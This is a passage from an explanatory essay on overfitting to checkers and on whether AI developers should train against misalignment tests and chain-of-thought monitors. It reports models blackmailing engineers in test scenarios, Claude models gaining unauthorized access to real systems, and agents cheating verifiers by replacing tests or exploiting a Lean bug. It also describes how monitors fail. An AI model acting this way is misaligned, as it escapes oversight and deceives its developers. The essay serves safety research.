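| Random sheets | Score of the best sheet | Score of the combined sheet | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

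Only the final sheet depends on any verdicts, so a single adaptive step is enough. No attacker is needed either. Dwork and colleagues describe an analyst who checks whether each measurement leans positive or negative in the data, then builds a model from those signs. On pure noise, with 1,000 measurements and 10,000 samples, the model appears to have a fit of about 0.25, although its true fit is zero.

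The two rates differ because the number of possible outcomes differs. Choosing the best of 1,000 fixed sheets has only 1,000 possible outcomes, while 1,000 verdicts of "above 50%" or "below 50%" can lead to 2^1,000 different final sheets. The logarithm of 2^1,000 is 100 times the logarithm of 1,000, and the bound on the error grows with the square root of the logarithm, so the bound is 10 times as large. With one such verdict per sheet, the bound is about 19 percentage points at 95% confidence, and the combined sheet's error reaches 10 points.

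### Limiting what a score reveals

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This greatly reduces the number of possible sequences of feedback, and the error in the reported best score grows only as (log(km)/m)^(1/3). For k = 1,000 submissions and m = 10,000 items, that is 0.12, ignoring constants. For a million submissions it is 0.13, whereas √(k/m) would be 10, too large to guarantee anything.

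Dwork and colleagues instead add random noise to each answer. The dataset then needs to grow only with the square root of the number of adaptive questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, rather than in direct proportion to that number.

### Why have reused benchmarks held up?

Researchers have reused some test sets for years, often with much less damage than the worst case. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Later gains on the old tests did not bring shrinking gains on the new ones, as would be expected if researchers had been fitting the old tests. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this drop to differences between the old and new images.

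Evidence from competitions is more mixed. Dwork and colleagues wrote that contests on Kaggle, a competition website, frequently showed significant overfitting. But Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to one Kaggle contest and found that public scores differed from scores on unused data by no more than chance would explain. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a later study of Kaggle contests in which public rankings predicted the final ones remarkably well. Deliberate attacks can still work. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes inferring the hidden answers in a real competition from the reported scores.

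One proposed reason is that researchers use scores much as the Ladder does. If they respond only when a new model clearly beats the previous best, most verdicts don't affect what they try next.

Another explanation is that models resemble one another. With 50,000 ImageNet test images, the simple bound allows about 550 models, fixed in advance, before a one-point error in some score becomes a concern. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that this number is larger when models tend to get the same images right and wrong, because each model then adds less variation for selection to exploit. The 2019 ImageNet study found little evidence favouring either explanation.

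These results are reassuring only about chance errors. A larger test set reduces those, but it can't expose a flaw that all its items miss. Testing the tiling program on thousands more perfect squares would never have revealed its poor results on other sizes. The people tuning image classifiers also couldn't rewrite the test, while some evolved programs could change the code around them.

### How much gets back, and how well is it used?

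A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and a score out of 10,000 carries at most about 13 bits. Written criticism or a log of failed tests can contain much more, and an answer key contains all the correct answers.

The amount of information in the feedback sets only an upper limit on the harm. The combined answer sheet took one bit from each score and gained ten percentage points because its method used every bit. ImageNet researchers saw far more detailed scores over many years and apparently fitted the test very little. An evolutionary search may gain nothing from its feedback, or may follow small improvements to a loophole, depending on the model and on what it is allowed to edit.

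Whether a system's weights are frozen is a poor guide to whether it has adapted to its checker. Developers can fit a frozen model closely to its checker by revising its prompt for months, while a model trained on a few hundred pass/fail verdicts receives at most a few hundred bits of information about its checker.

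## Should a test for misalignment be trained on or held back?

A developer can treat whole trained models as the candidates and a test for misalignment as the checker. A model is aligned if it does what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching, and misaligned otherwise. An accepted error is then a misaligned model that passes the test. The generator consists of the developer's list of training ideas and the training runs that try them out.

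Matt MacDermott, who wrote the Alignment Forum post with the French-speaker example, argued there in March 2025 that developers should save such a test for finished models instead of training on it. He starts from three premises:

1. Only 10% of the developer's training ideas produce an aligned model.
2. The test is right 90% of the time. Aligned models pass with a probability of 90%, and misaligned models fail with a probability of 90%.
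3. The test is easy to circumvent. Any misaligned model that fails has almost the same weights as some misaligned model that passes.

He then compares two procedures. In the first, the developer trains a model with a random idea from the list, tests it at the end, and if it fails, discards it and starts again with another random idea. In the second, the developer adds to the training objective a penalty for failing the test, so that training pushes the model to pass.

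### The part that follows from Bayes' rule

Out of 100 models trained without the penalty, the premises imply these results:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 | 90 |

Eighteen models pass and nine of those are aligned, so retrying until a model passes gives a 50% chance of an aligned one and takes 5.6 training runs on average. This is the earlier filtering formula applied to models instead of programs. The result follows from the first two premises if each retry is an independent draw. The third premise doesn't affect it, because retrying doesn't move a failing model towards the nearby passing one.

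The test's 90% accuracy describes models trained without the penalty, so Bayes' rule doesn't show what the penalty would do. MacDermott expects the penalty to turn each misaligned model that the test would catch into a similar one that is still misaligned but passes. All 100 models would then pass and only 10 would be aligned, the same number as with no test. He acknowledges that nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect training.

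Suppose the penalty makes a fraction h of the 81% of models that are detectably misaligned aligned, and only teaches the rest to pass. The share of aligned models is then 10% + 81% · h. MacDermott's estimate is the case where h is zero. If h is about 49%, training produces the same share of aligned models as retrying, but takes one run instead of 5.6. If h is higher, training produces a larger share.

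Some evidence suggests that h is low when the training examples resemble the test. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, describes attempts to stop models from blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios. Training on similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail but didn't reduce misalignment on audits that developers had kept out of training.

### Fewer good ideas and a weaker test

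MacDermott accepts that selection can't make up for a bad starting point. If 1% of ideas produce aligned models, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a model is aligned rise from 1:99 to 2:99 once it passes, so just under 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

Selection also loses most of its advantage over training in this case. When aligned models pass 90% of the time and misaligned ones 45%, training on the test would match selection if h were only 1.8%.

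MacDermott notes that several decent tests could be as good as one very good test if they are independent. With seven independent tests of this weaker kind, the share of aligned models among those that pass all seven would rise to 56%, but only about one model in 118 would pass. Tests that share blind spots would help less, like the nine judges that were only as useful as about two independent ones.

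It is also hard to know how accurate a test for misalignment is. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes running its training monitor on a varied set of known reward hacks. The monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. That figure covers only failures the company already knew about, although it looks like MacDermott's second premise.

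Unfamiliar failures can be much harder to catch. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, was unsure whether current methods alone could reliably catch a misaligned leading model about a year from then.

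### Ideas that succeed or fail together

Training ideas may not be independent. The same community produces most of them, and they rely on similar models and data. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. The test is as accurate as before, and its errors are independent between runs:

| First model to pass | Chance it is aligned, independent ideas | Chance it is aligned, ideas that work or fail together |
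|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Second attempt | 50% | 10% |
| Third attempt | 50% | 1.2% |
| Any attempt, with no limit on retries | 50% | 10% |

If the ideas either all work or all fail, one failure is evidence against all of them. One failure and one pass cancel out, so the chance that the ideas work returns to the original 10%. With unlimited retries, some model eventually passes whether or not the ideas work, so the eventual pass isn't evidence that they do. The hard programming tasks described earlier had the same problem, because only wrong programs could pass and enough draws always produced one.

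A developer who suspects this kind of correlation should therefore consider the number of failures, and may do better to stop than to keep retrying. Real ideas probably fall between the two extremes. Under MacDermott's post, one commenter expected a lot of correlation, and the reply was that retrying matters only if some ideas work and others don't.

### Learning from a failed model

MacDermott concedes that developers normally use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which makes the process adaptive and allows overfitting. He thinks this is a much smaller problem in practice than training on the test. Evidence from reused benchmarks supports him when the test's errors come from chance, but not when all its items miss the same thing.

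Learning from failures can improve on random retries. A reply to MacDermott on the Alignment Forum recommends using a good test to identify bad ideas and drop them. Suppose each idea either always produces an aligned model or never does. Whenever a model passes, the developer trains a second model with the same idea, and accepts the idea only if both pass. An accepted idea is then good 90% of the time, and the process takes about 13 training runs on average. This works only if the test's errors vary between runs. If a bad idea produces models that all exploit the same blind spot, a second pass gives no further evidence that the idea is good.

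Learning from the verdicts can also do harm. A developer who keeps adjusting one training recipe until its models pass the test will accept a change that hides misalignment as readily as one that removes it. This is the penalty applied by hand, with far fewer verdicts.

### No neutral starting point

The same reply argues that a developer can't keep every sign of alignment out of training, because ordinary training objectives already reward many things that correlate with alignment. Training without a particular test therefore doesn't give a neutral starting point. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda makes a similar argument, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026). He writes that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, and that he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for a model's behaviour but not for its internal workings.

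The reply then writes Bayes' rule so that it covers any training procedure:

odds(aligned | pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] · odds(aligned)

Training on the test can change every term on the right. It usually makes the test less informative, which lowers the ratio in brackets, but it may also make aligned models more common. In MacDermott's example, when the test is held back, the starting odds of alignment are 1:9 and the ratio is 9, so the final odds are even. If training on the test reduces the ratio to 1, it must also raise the starting odds ninefold to do equally well. According to the reply, neither policy is always better.

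Retraining is also expensive. At the reply's illustrative figure of $10 billion per run, MacDermott's procedure would cost about $56 billion on average. Few developers could afford that, and a developer with money for only one run would face an 82% chance that the model fails the test.

The value of holding the test back then depends on what the developer would do with a model that fails it. A developer that would release the model anyway gains nothing, because its chance of releasing an aligned model is 10%, the same as MacDermott expects from training on the test. A developer that would cancel the release has a 9% chance of releasing a misaligned model, compared with the 90% MacDermott estimates for training on the test.

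The reply also challenges the step from the third premise to an h of zero. A failing model can be close to a passing one without training moving it there. A penalty of one unit could be enough to move it if the rest of the training objective scores the two models equally, but will change little if the rest already scores the failing model ten units better. How close aligned models are also matters, since training might reach one of those first.

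The effect of training on the test could also depend on timing. A model early in training may be unable to fake good answers, so pressure to pass might shape its values, whereas later the same pressure might only teach it to fake good answers. The reply compares this to tests of character that work on children but not on adults. The argument is plausible, but the reply presents no experiments to support it.

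### How much does training have to help?

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, another Alignment Forum post, turns the question into a threshold. It divides the models that training might produce into three groups: aligned models (A), misaligned models that the monitor can detect (W), and misaligned models that it can't detect (S). The post assumes that training on the monitor removes the whole of group W. It then defines R as the factor by which training changes the ratio of aligned models to undetectable ones. The chance of an undetectable misaligned model doesn't rise as long as

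R ≥ 1 + P(W)/P(A)

In the post's example, 30% of models are aligned, 60% are detectably misaligned and up to 10% are undetectable, so R must be at least 3:

| | Aligned | Detectably misaligned | Undetectably misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the monitor | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After, with R = 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| After, with R = 3 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The threshold is strict because it requires that, on balance, all the models that would have been detectably misaligned become aligned instead. It also rises as the monitor catches more models, because more models could then end up undetectably misaligned.

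Retrying doesn't meet this standard either. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* points out that discarding detected models and starting again with independent draws is a pure filter, which is the row with R = 1. In MacDermott's example, his pessimistic estimate for training corresponds to an R of 0.1. Training would need an R of 0.9 to match retrying, and the post's threshold is 9.1.

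The right comparison depends on what the developer would otherwise do with the failed model. If they would discard it and try again, training only needs to work better than retrying. If they would keep it under supervision and study it, the stricter threshold is more relevant, because training would replace a known problem with a possible hidden one.

Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure R. The post admits that it replaces one vague question, whether to train, with another, how well the training will generalize. Replying to a critic in the comments, the author argues that training on examples the monitor finds can still be reasonable for failures that are frequent and individually minor, such as deliberately poor work, because seeing the same failure repeatedly has little value.

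### Training on a robust detector

The case for training on the test is stronger if the test is hard to circumvent, which means rejecting MacDermott's third premise. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that developers could use a detector to study how to prevent misalignment, by repeatedly adjusting their methods against it or even training on it. This would be more useful with a more robust detector. A commenter asked whether any detector could withstand such use.

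An experiment by the research organization FAR suggests that training on a test for misalignment can sometimes make models honest. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes the experiment, in which a lie detector that read a model's internal activity helped to label responses, and the model then learned from the labels. When the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, the trained models lied less than 25% of the time. Strong penalties for moving away from an honest starting model also produced honesty, as did learning from responses collected in advance. With detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning mostly failed to make the models honest.

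MacDermott's hypothetical test catches 90% of misaligned models, so it would look strong by this standard. But an accurate test can still be circumvented, and MacDermott assumes that his can be. The experiment shows that this assumption doesn't hold for every detector. However, the experiment concerned lies in individual responses, which are much easier to label than the aims of a whole model. Lying in just under a quarter of responses would also be a serious fault in a released model, and the detector used in training would be poor at finding the remaining lies.

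### Training on one test and measuring with another

A developer with several tests can train on some and hold back the rest. Suppose there are two tests, each as accurate as MacDermott's, with independent errors, and training on one leaves the other as accurate as before:

| How the developer uses the tests | Aligned share of models that pass | Average runs per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back both | 90% | 11.1 |
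| Trains on one, h = 0 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Trains on one, h = 25% | 80% | 2.9 |
| Trains on one, h = 50% | 90% | 2.0 |
| Trains on both, h = 0 | 10% | 1.0 |

Holding back a second test limits how much the developer loses if they are wrong about h. Even if training on the first test achieves nothing, the developer still gets the 50% that MacDermott's procedure gives with a single test. If training works moderately well, the developer gets nearly the same result as from holding back both tests, with about a quarter as many runs.

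*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends a split of this kind, unlike *The Most Forbidden Technique*, which says that developers should never train on a method they use to detect misbehaviour. How well the split works depends on how much the tests' errors overlap. For example, Nanda suggests training against a frozen probe, then building a new one to measure the result. The new probe may still work, but two probes that read the same internal activity are likely to miss some of the same misbehaviour.

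Developers could measure the overlap directly. One commenter proposes training against one of several detection methods, then recording how much the bad behaviour falls and how much worse the other methods become at finding what remains. The post on scheming monitors suggests a similar way to estimate R, but a critic in its comments doubts that researchers have enough independent methods to do this yet.

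Training can also affect a test that is held back. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that rewarding only a model's outputs can change its written reasoning and make that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

In the most serious of the four cybersecurity incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 kept interpreting signs that it was on the real internet as part of a simulation. For the investigation, Anthropic built a new test for this biased reasoning and held it out of training. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the bias on this test, and the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rates of it among Anthropic's production models. Because the test played no part in training, an improvement on it is better evidence of a real change than the same improvement on the exercises.

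### What developers keep out of training

Developers' stated policies focus largely on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The chain of thought is useful for finding misbehaviour, but OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that researchers worry changes in training could easily make it less useful.

Anthropic's policy became firmer over time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that when Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4, it had not clearly decided whether to keep the chain of thought away from training signals. Later in 2025, Anthropic announced changes to training intended to make its models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

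By April 2026, Anthropic stated that it did not directly train against its training monitors, alignment audits or deployment monitors. It also excluded public alignment tests from the training data and built no close copies of its tests for use in training. The company acknowledged that the results still influence training indirectly, because it acts on what the tests find. To limit this, it uses three separate sets of data:

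- **Test set:** Monitors and audits look for problems. Developers don't train on them or use them to compare possible fixes.
- **Validation set:** When a problem appears, developers build a small, fixed test that recreates it and use that to compare fixes.
- **Training set:** The data for the fix comes from a third source, different from both.

If a model refuses too many harmless requests, Anthropic considers it reasonable to train directly on examples of the right behaviour. If a model exploits a faulty reward, the company tries to fix the reward. For rarer and subtler problems, such as blackmail, it looks for the cause first, and fixing blackmail took several months. It left some behaviours alone, including whistleblowing, because it had not studied their causes thoroughly enough.

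This resembles the split between tests used for training and tests used for measurement. It also partly addresses the worry about developers who learn from failures, since a fix aimed at a known cause is less likely to merely satisfy the test. But the test set still loses some independence each time its results lead to a change, and outsiders can't easily check how often that happens.

The policy has been hard to follow. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company was unsure how much this had changed the models' reasoning.

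Redwood Research argued that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the error. At a rate of 8%, 100 samples have a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one affected sample. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so 100 random samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including it. Redwood therefore also suggested an automatic check that changes only the chain of thought and tests whether the reward changes.

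OpenAI made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that some of the models grading OpenAI's training runs could see the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of the attempts in training. OpenAI found the problem with a new automatic scanning system. OpenAI's measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely, but warned that training runs are now so large that an influence too weak to detect in the grades could still change what a model writes.

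Developers can also create tests after training ends, so that model can't have been trained on them directly. In September 2026, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to identify which of the alignment evaluations it had built this way. OpenAI also cautioned in the update that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

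## If a generator must be trained on a fixed checker, what limits the damage?

Developers often can't keep a checker out of training, because it is their only source of reward. They can still log every prompt, output, verdict and weight update, and look for signs that errors the checker accepts are becoming more common. But Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete log can't guarantee that a monitor will find these errors, or that a controller will reduce them without losing correct outputs. Any guarantee requires some information about correctness from outside the checker.

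### Two answer keys for one training run

The proof compares two answer keys that both fit the verdicts. Suppose a test suite accepts every program of types X and Y. Under the first key, X programs are correct and Y programs are accepted errors. The second key reverses this. A developer trains the same generator twice with the same random choices, and the only difference is which key is true:

1. Both runs start with the same weights, so they pick the same task and write the same program.
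2. The suite returns the same verdict, because the verdict depends only on the program.
3. The same verdict leads to the same weight update, so the next programs are identical too.

The two runs therefore produce identical logs, however long they last. The log would also be the same if the key marked every accepted program as correct. So a monitor that raised an alarm in 90% of runs with accepted errors would also raise it in 90% of matching runs with no accepted errors.

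Knowing that errors exist isn't enough to identify which programs are wrong, because any prediction a monitor makes about a particular accepted program is right under one of the two keys and wrong under the other.

Control fails for the same reason. Suppose a controller adds a correction to each weight update to make accepted errors less likely without making correct programs less likely. Under the first key, it must make Y less likely but not X, and under the second, the reverse. The log is the same under both keys, so the controller makes the same update, which cannot satisfy both requirements.

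These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible answer key, but a monitor may still work well on a particular task. Anyone who reads a log full of "Thought process:" can see that it doesn't answer a mathematics question, because knowing the task eliminates some of the possible keys. That knowledge helps less with a program that looks correct and fails only on negative numbers.

### Staying close to the start

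A KL penalty and early stopping both limit how far training moves the generator, and neither adds information about which accepted outputs are wrong.

If training starts at the reference generator, with pass rate s, and follows the exact gradient, the penalty keeps the KL divergence at or below (1 − s)/β. The total probability of accepted errors can't change by more than the square root of half the KL divergence. In the running example, s is 32.7% and accepted errors make up 4.2% of all outputs. To guarantee that they rise by no more than five percentage points, the developer would need a β of about 135. At that setting, the best generator under the penalty passes 32.9% of the time, so training could barely improve the pass rate. Actual runs may do much better than this worst case.

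Tightly limiting how much training can change the generator is most useful when the starting generator rarely makes errors that the checker accepts. The limit doesn't determine whether the change improves the generator or makes it worse. Moya and colleagues tested another penalty, which discourages the generator from settling where small weight changes strongly affect its reward. They scored the same runs with two opposite answer keys. Strengthening the penalty created a period under one key in which errors fell and correct outputs didn't, but eliminated all such periods under the other key.

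Early stopping has the same limitation. In one experiment, the same training run was scored under three answer keys. The share of correct outputs kept rising under two of them and eventually fell under the third. A stopping rule that used only the log would stop at the same step in all three cases. To find the peak, a developer needs true labels at several checkpoints. About 400 labelled outputs per checkpoint would measure accuracy to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

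Even without labels, stopping training early leaves less time for a rare error to be rewarded, but it also cuts short any useful learning.

### Rare errors with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely when a checker's scoring errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but their frequency falls slowly as their size increases.

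A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a checker's score is the true score plus an error, and training shifts the generator so that 1% of its outputs have an error of at least x. The average score rises by about 0.01x. The KL divergence depends on how rare such errors were at the start. In the table, the heavy-tailed checker makes an error of at least x with probability 1/x², and the other checker's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1:

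| Size of error, x | Gain in average score | KL divergence, heavy-tailed errors | KL divergence, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.08 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.13 | 500,000 |

With normal errors, the KL divergence grows faster than the gain in score, so the penalty eventually exceeds the gain from larger errors. But when errors are heavy-tailed, the gain grows much faster than the KL divergence, and even a β of 1,000 doesn't help. If 1% of outputs moved to an x of one million and the other 99% stayed as they were, the penalty would be about 220 and the gain about 10,000. The average score can therefore rise greatly while the true score doesn't improve at all.

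Pass/fail verdicts can't cause this particular failure because no output scores above 1. Capping a graded score has a similar effect, since a large enough β can then outweigh any possible gain. But a cap doesn't show which high-scoring outputs are wrong.

### What true labels add

In an audit, somebody or something more reliable than the checker determines whether an accepted output is correct. Each label rules out every answer key that disagrees with it. Moya and colleagues use the labels to correct training in three steps:

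1. From the audited errors, estimate the direction in weight space that most quickly increases the probability of accepted errors.
2. Remove the part of that direction that would change the pass rate.
3. Add a step in the opposite direction to the ordinary update, multiplied by a chosen strength λ.

The second step protects correct outputs. If the checker accepts all correct outputs and the correction does not change the pass rate, any probability removed from accepted errors must go to correct outputs. In one bandit experiment, a version without this step initially reduced the probability of both.

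Errors become less common only if the correction outweighs the push that the verdicts give them. Under stronger assumptions, including audits that cover all the errors the generator makes, the error share after time t is at most

e^(−λκt) · q(0) + D/(4λκ)

Here q(0) is the starting error share, D is an upper limit on how strongly the verdicts push towards errors, and κ measures how much of the error direction remains after the second step. The first term fades, and the second is a limit that stronger correction lowers, though only for exact, very small updates.

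On the digit-replacement task, ordinary training left only 2.2% of answers correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted output could be audited, and 95.2% when each had a one-in-four chance of an audit.

The task suited the method because one shortcut accounted for the planted errors, so a sample of them revealed a lot about the rest, and because software could label every answer exactly. Human auditors would make mistakes, and checking a quarter of accepted outputs can take many labels. A run of 300 steps with 256 outputs each, half of them accepted, would need 9,600. Alternating with an exact checker, as Egashira and colleagues did, also supplies true labels, but few tasks have such a checker.

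Noticing a problem can take far fewer labels than correcting it. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, each exploited pattern had been rewarded at least 234 times before exploitation began. Randomly auditing 1% of accepted outputs would have had about a 90% chance of catching such a pattern at least once by then, though someone would still have had to recognize that one bad output as the start of a trend.

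### Looking for blind spots before training

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests checkers before training by fuzzing them, that is, by running them on large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs. The procedure generates many kinds of wrong outputs, runs both the checker and a stricter version on them, and flags those that only the original checker accepts.

Ray wrote deliberately flawed checkers for arithmetic, short programs and tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. The checkers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 56% of the wrong programs and 87% of the wrong tool calls. These rates apply to outputs designed to fool the checkers, so they don't predict how often ordinary outputs would.

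The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number but didn't present it as the final answer. Whether accepting them is an error depends on how strictly the developer wants the model to follow a format. Another checker, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A zero error rate can therefore mean that the checker didn't examine the outputs.

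Ray then repaired the flawed tool-call checker one step at a time:

| Latest check added | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| The call names the right tool | 374 |
| The values are right | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| Nothing surrounds the command | 0 |

After five checks, the acceptance rate had fallen from 87% to 12%. But the test set mixed eight kinds of error, so the 62 calls still accepted were probably nearly all the examples of one kind. A generator that learned to put its command inside other text could still have passed almost every time.

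Simple searches found such weaknesses quickly. Given a fixed list of possible outputs, a search using only the flawed arithmetic checker's verdicts found an accepted error within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in all 100. The strict checkers allowed no exploits, but Ray designed both them and the attacks, and fuzzing can't rule out a kind of error that nobody thought to generate.

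### Repairs that leave other routes open

Fixing one blind spot in the checker can make training reinforce another more strongly. GRPO gives a passing output an advantage of √((1 − s)/s), where s is the group's pass rate. Suppose a widespread exploit keeps the pass rate at 90%. An output with a different error that the checker also accepts then gets an advantage of 0.33. If a repair blocks the exploit and the pass rate drops to 30%, that output's advantage rises to 1.53, although the checker still gives it the same verdict.

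One repair is often not enough for agents that work on a computer, because they can interfere with files, programs and the tests themselves. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 computer tasks and found successful cheats on 22%. One task allowed separate attacks through fake packages, processes and programs.

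The repair method first moves the checker into a separate workspace and copies over only the files it needs to grade. Two models then take turns, one attacking the checker and the other repairing it. The attacker can read the checker's code, which helps a weaker model find flaws that a stronger one might find without seeing the code. Before accepting a repair, the system reviews the change, reruns known good solutions, and has a model solve the task again from scratch.

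The researchers used GPT-5.6-Luna to repair 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, and then had stronger models attack them. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, as percentages of attempts:

| State of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed with the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
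| Separate workspace only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, not validated | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| One repair, validated | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Repeated repairs, validated | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

For the single repairs, the system collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task, then repaired the checker against all of them at once. Repeated repair blocked more attacks because each new search targeted the updated checker. In one programming task, the separate workspace still received a whole folder from the agent, so the agent could replace the tests with its own. The loop then restricted the transfer to the file the agent was supposed to change.

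Validation matters because a repair can also reject good work. Without validation, a single repair cut honest passes by ten percentage points. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which 62% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Even after repeated repairs to the checker, Opus 5 succeeded in nearly two thirds of attacks when it could read the checker's code. A generator in training usually can't read the code, but it gets many more attempts and learns from the results. If it tried to cheat one time in ten and succeeded in 12% of those attempts, about three in every 256 outputs would earn rewards for cheating. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation of single patterns at about two per 256. The comparison is only rough, because their figure comes from one small model on different tasks and the cheats here may not share a pattern. Still,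 it suggests that even after a large drop in successful attacks, enough may remain for training to reinforce cheating.

### Checkers with almost no blind spots

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A correct kernel accepts a proof only if the formal statement follows from Lean's basic assumptions, so a generator trained against it won't learn to pass with a false proof, however long it trains.

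However, the developer usually starts with a problem in ordinary mathematical language, which somebody has to translate into formal language. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems. Across 13 versions, their software flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them. These counts don't give an error rate, because the versions overlap and half of the 398 were unproved assumptions in a single collection.

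Some faults in the translations came from Lean's conventions. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula can look right on the page and mean something else in Lean. Other translations left out a condition or part of the question.

The most useful fault for a generator in training is a set of contradictory assumptions, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. One problem assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a sequence, but Lean's definition made 0 a period of every sequence. No sequence could satisfy the assumption, so the theorem was trivially true. A generator that learned to look for contradictions first could pass every problem with this kind of fault, whereas a missing condition usually makes only one problem easier.

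Faults in a problem's statement can also make it impossible to solve. Two proving models solved none of 20 faulty problems, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two.

The software around the kernel can also miss faulty proofs. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success when the kernel had not properly checked a proof. At least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that such models will find any loophole that increases reward. These proofs show that a model can find a loophole, but they are too few to show that training made such exploits more common.

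The risk increases if a language model also writes the formal statements. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove those statements. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepts are correct, no matter how reliable the proof checker is.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes how to test for contradictory assumptions by replacing a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary claim. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other. The project added this test after a translated formula passed review as faithful even though no values could satisfy its assumptions.

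Another approach is to look for errors in the statements a proof assumes. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper, assumed several published theorems without proving them in Lean. The researchers then had an agent built on GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to derive an implausibly strong result from these theorems or find a counterexample to one of them. The audit found that one published statement was false and that one translation into Lean didn't match its source. The researchers then began to replace the assumed theorems with full Lean proofs.

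### Seventeen million lines and one statement

This kind of checking has worked even on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean containing the proof, which was found with Anthropic's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

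The two parts needed different kinds of checking. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. It is a couple of lines long but relies on many definitions. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly, so a subtly easier theorem couldn't have been substituted.

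To check the proof itself, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, then checked the file. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), disagreements between such kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. Two of these kernels come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is consistent. Because the exported file contained only the proof, malicious code in the original source couldn't interfere with these checks.

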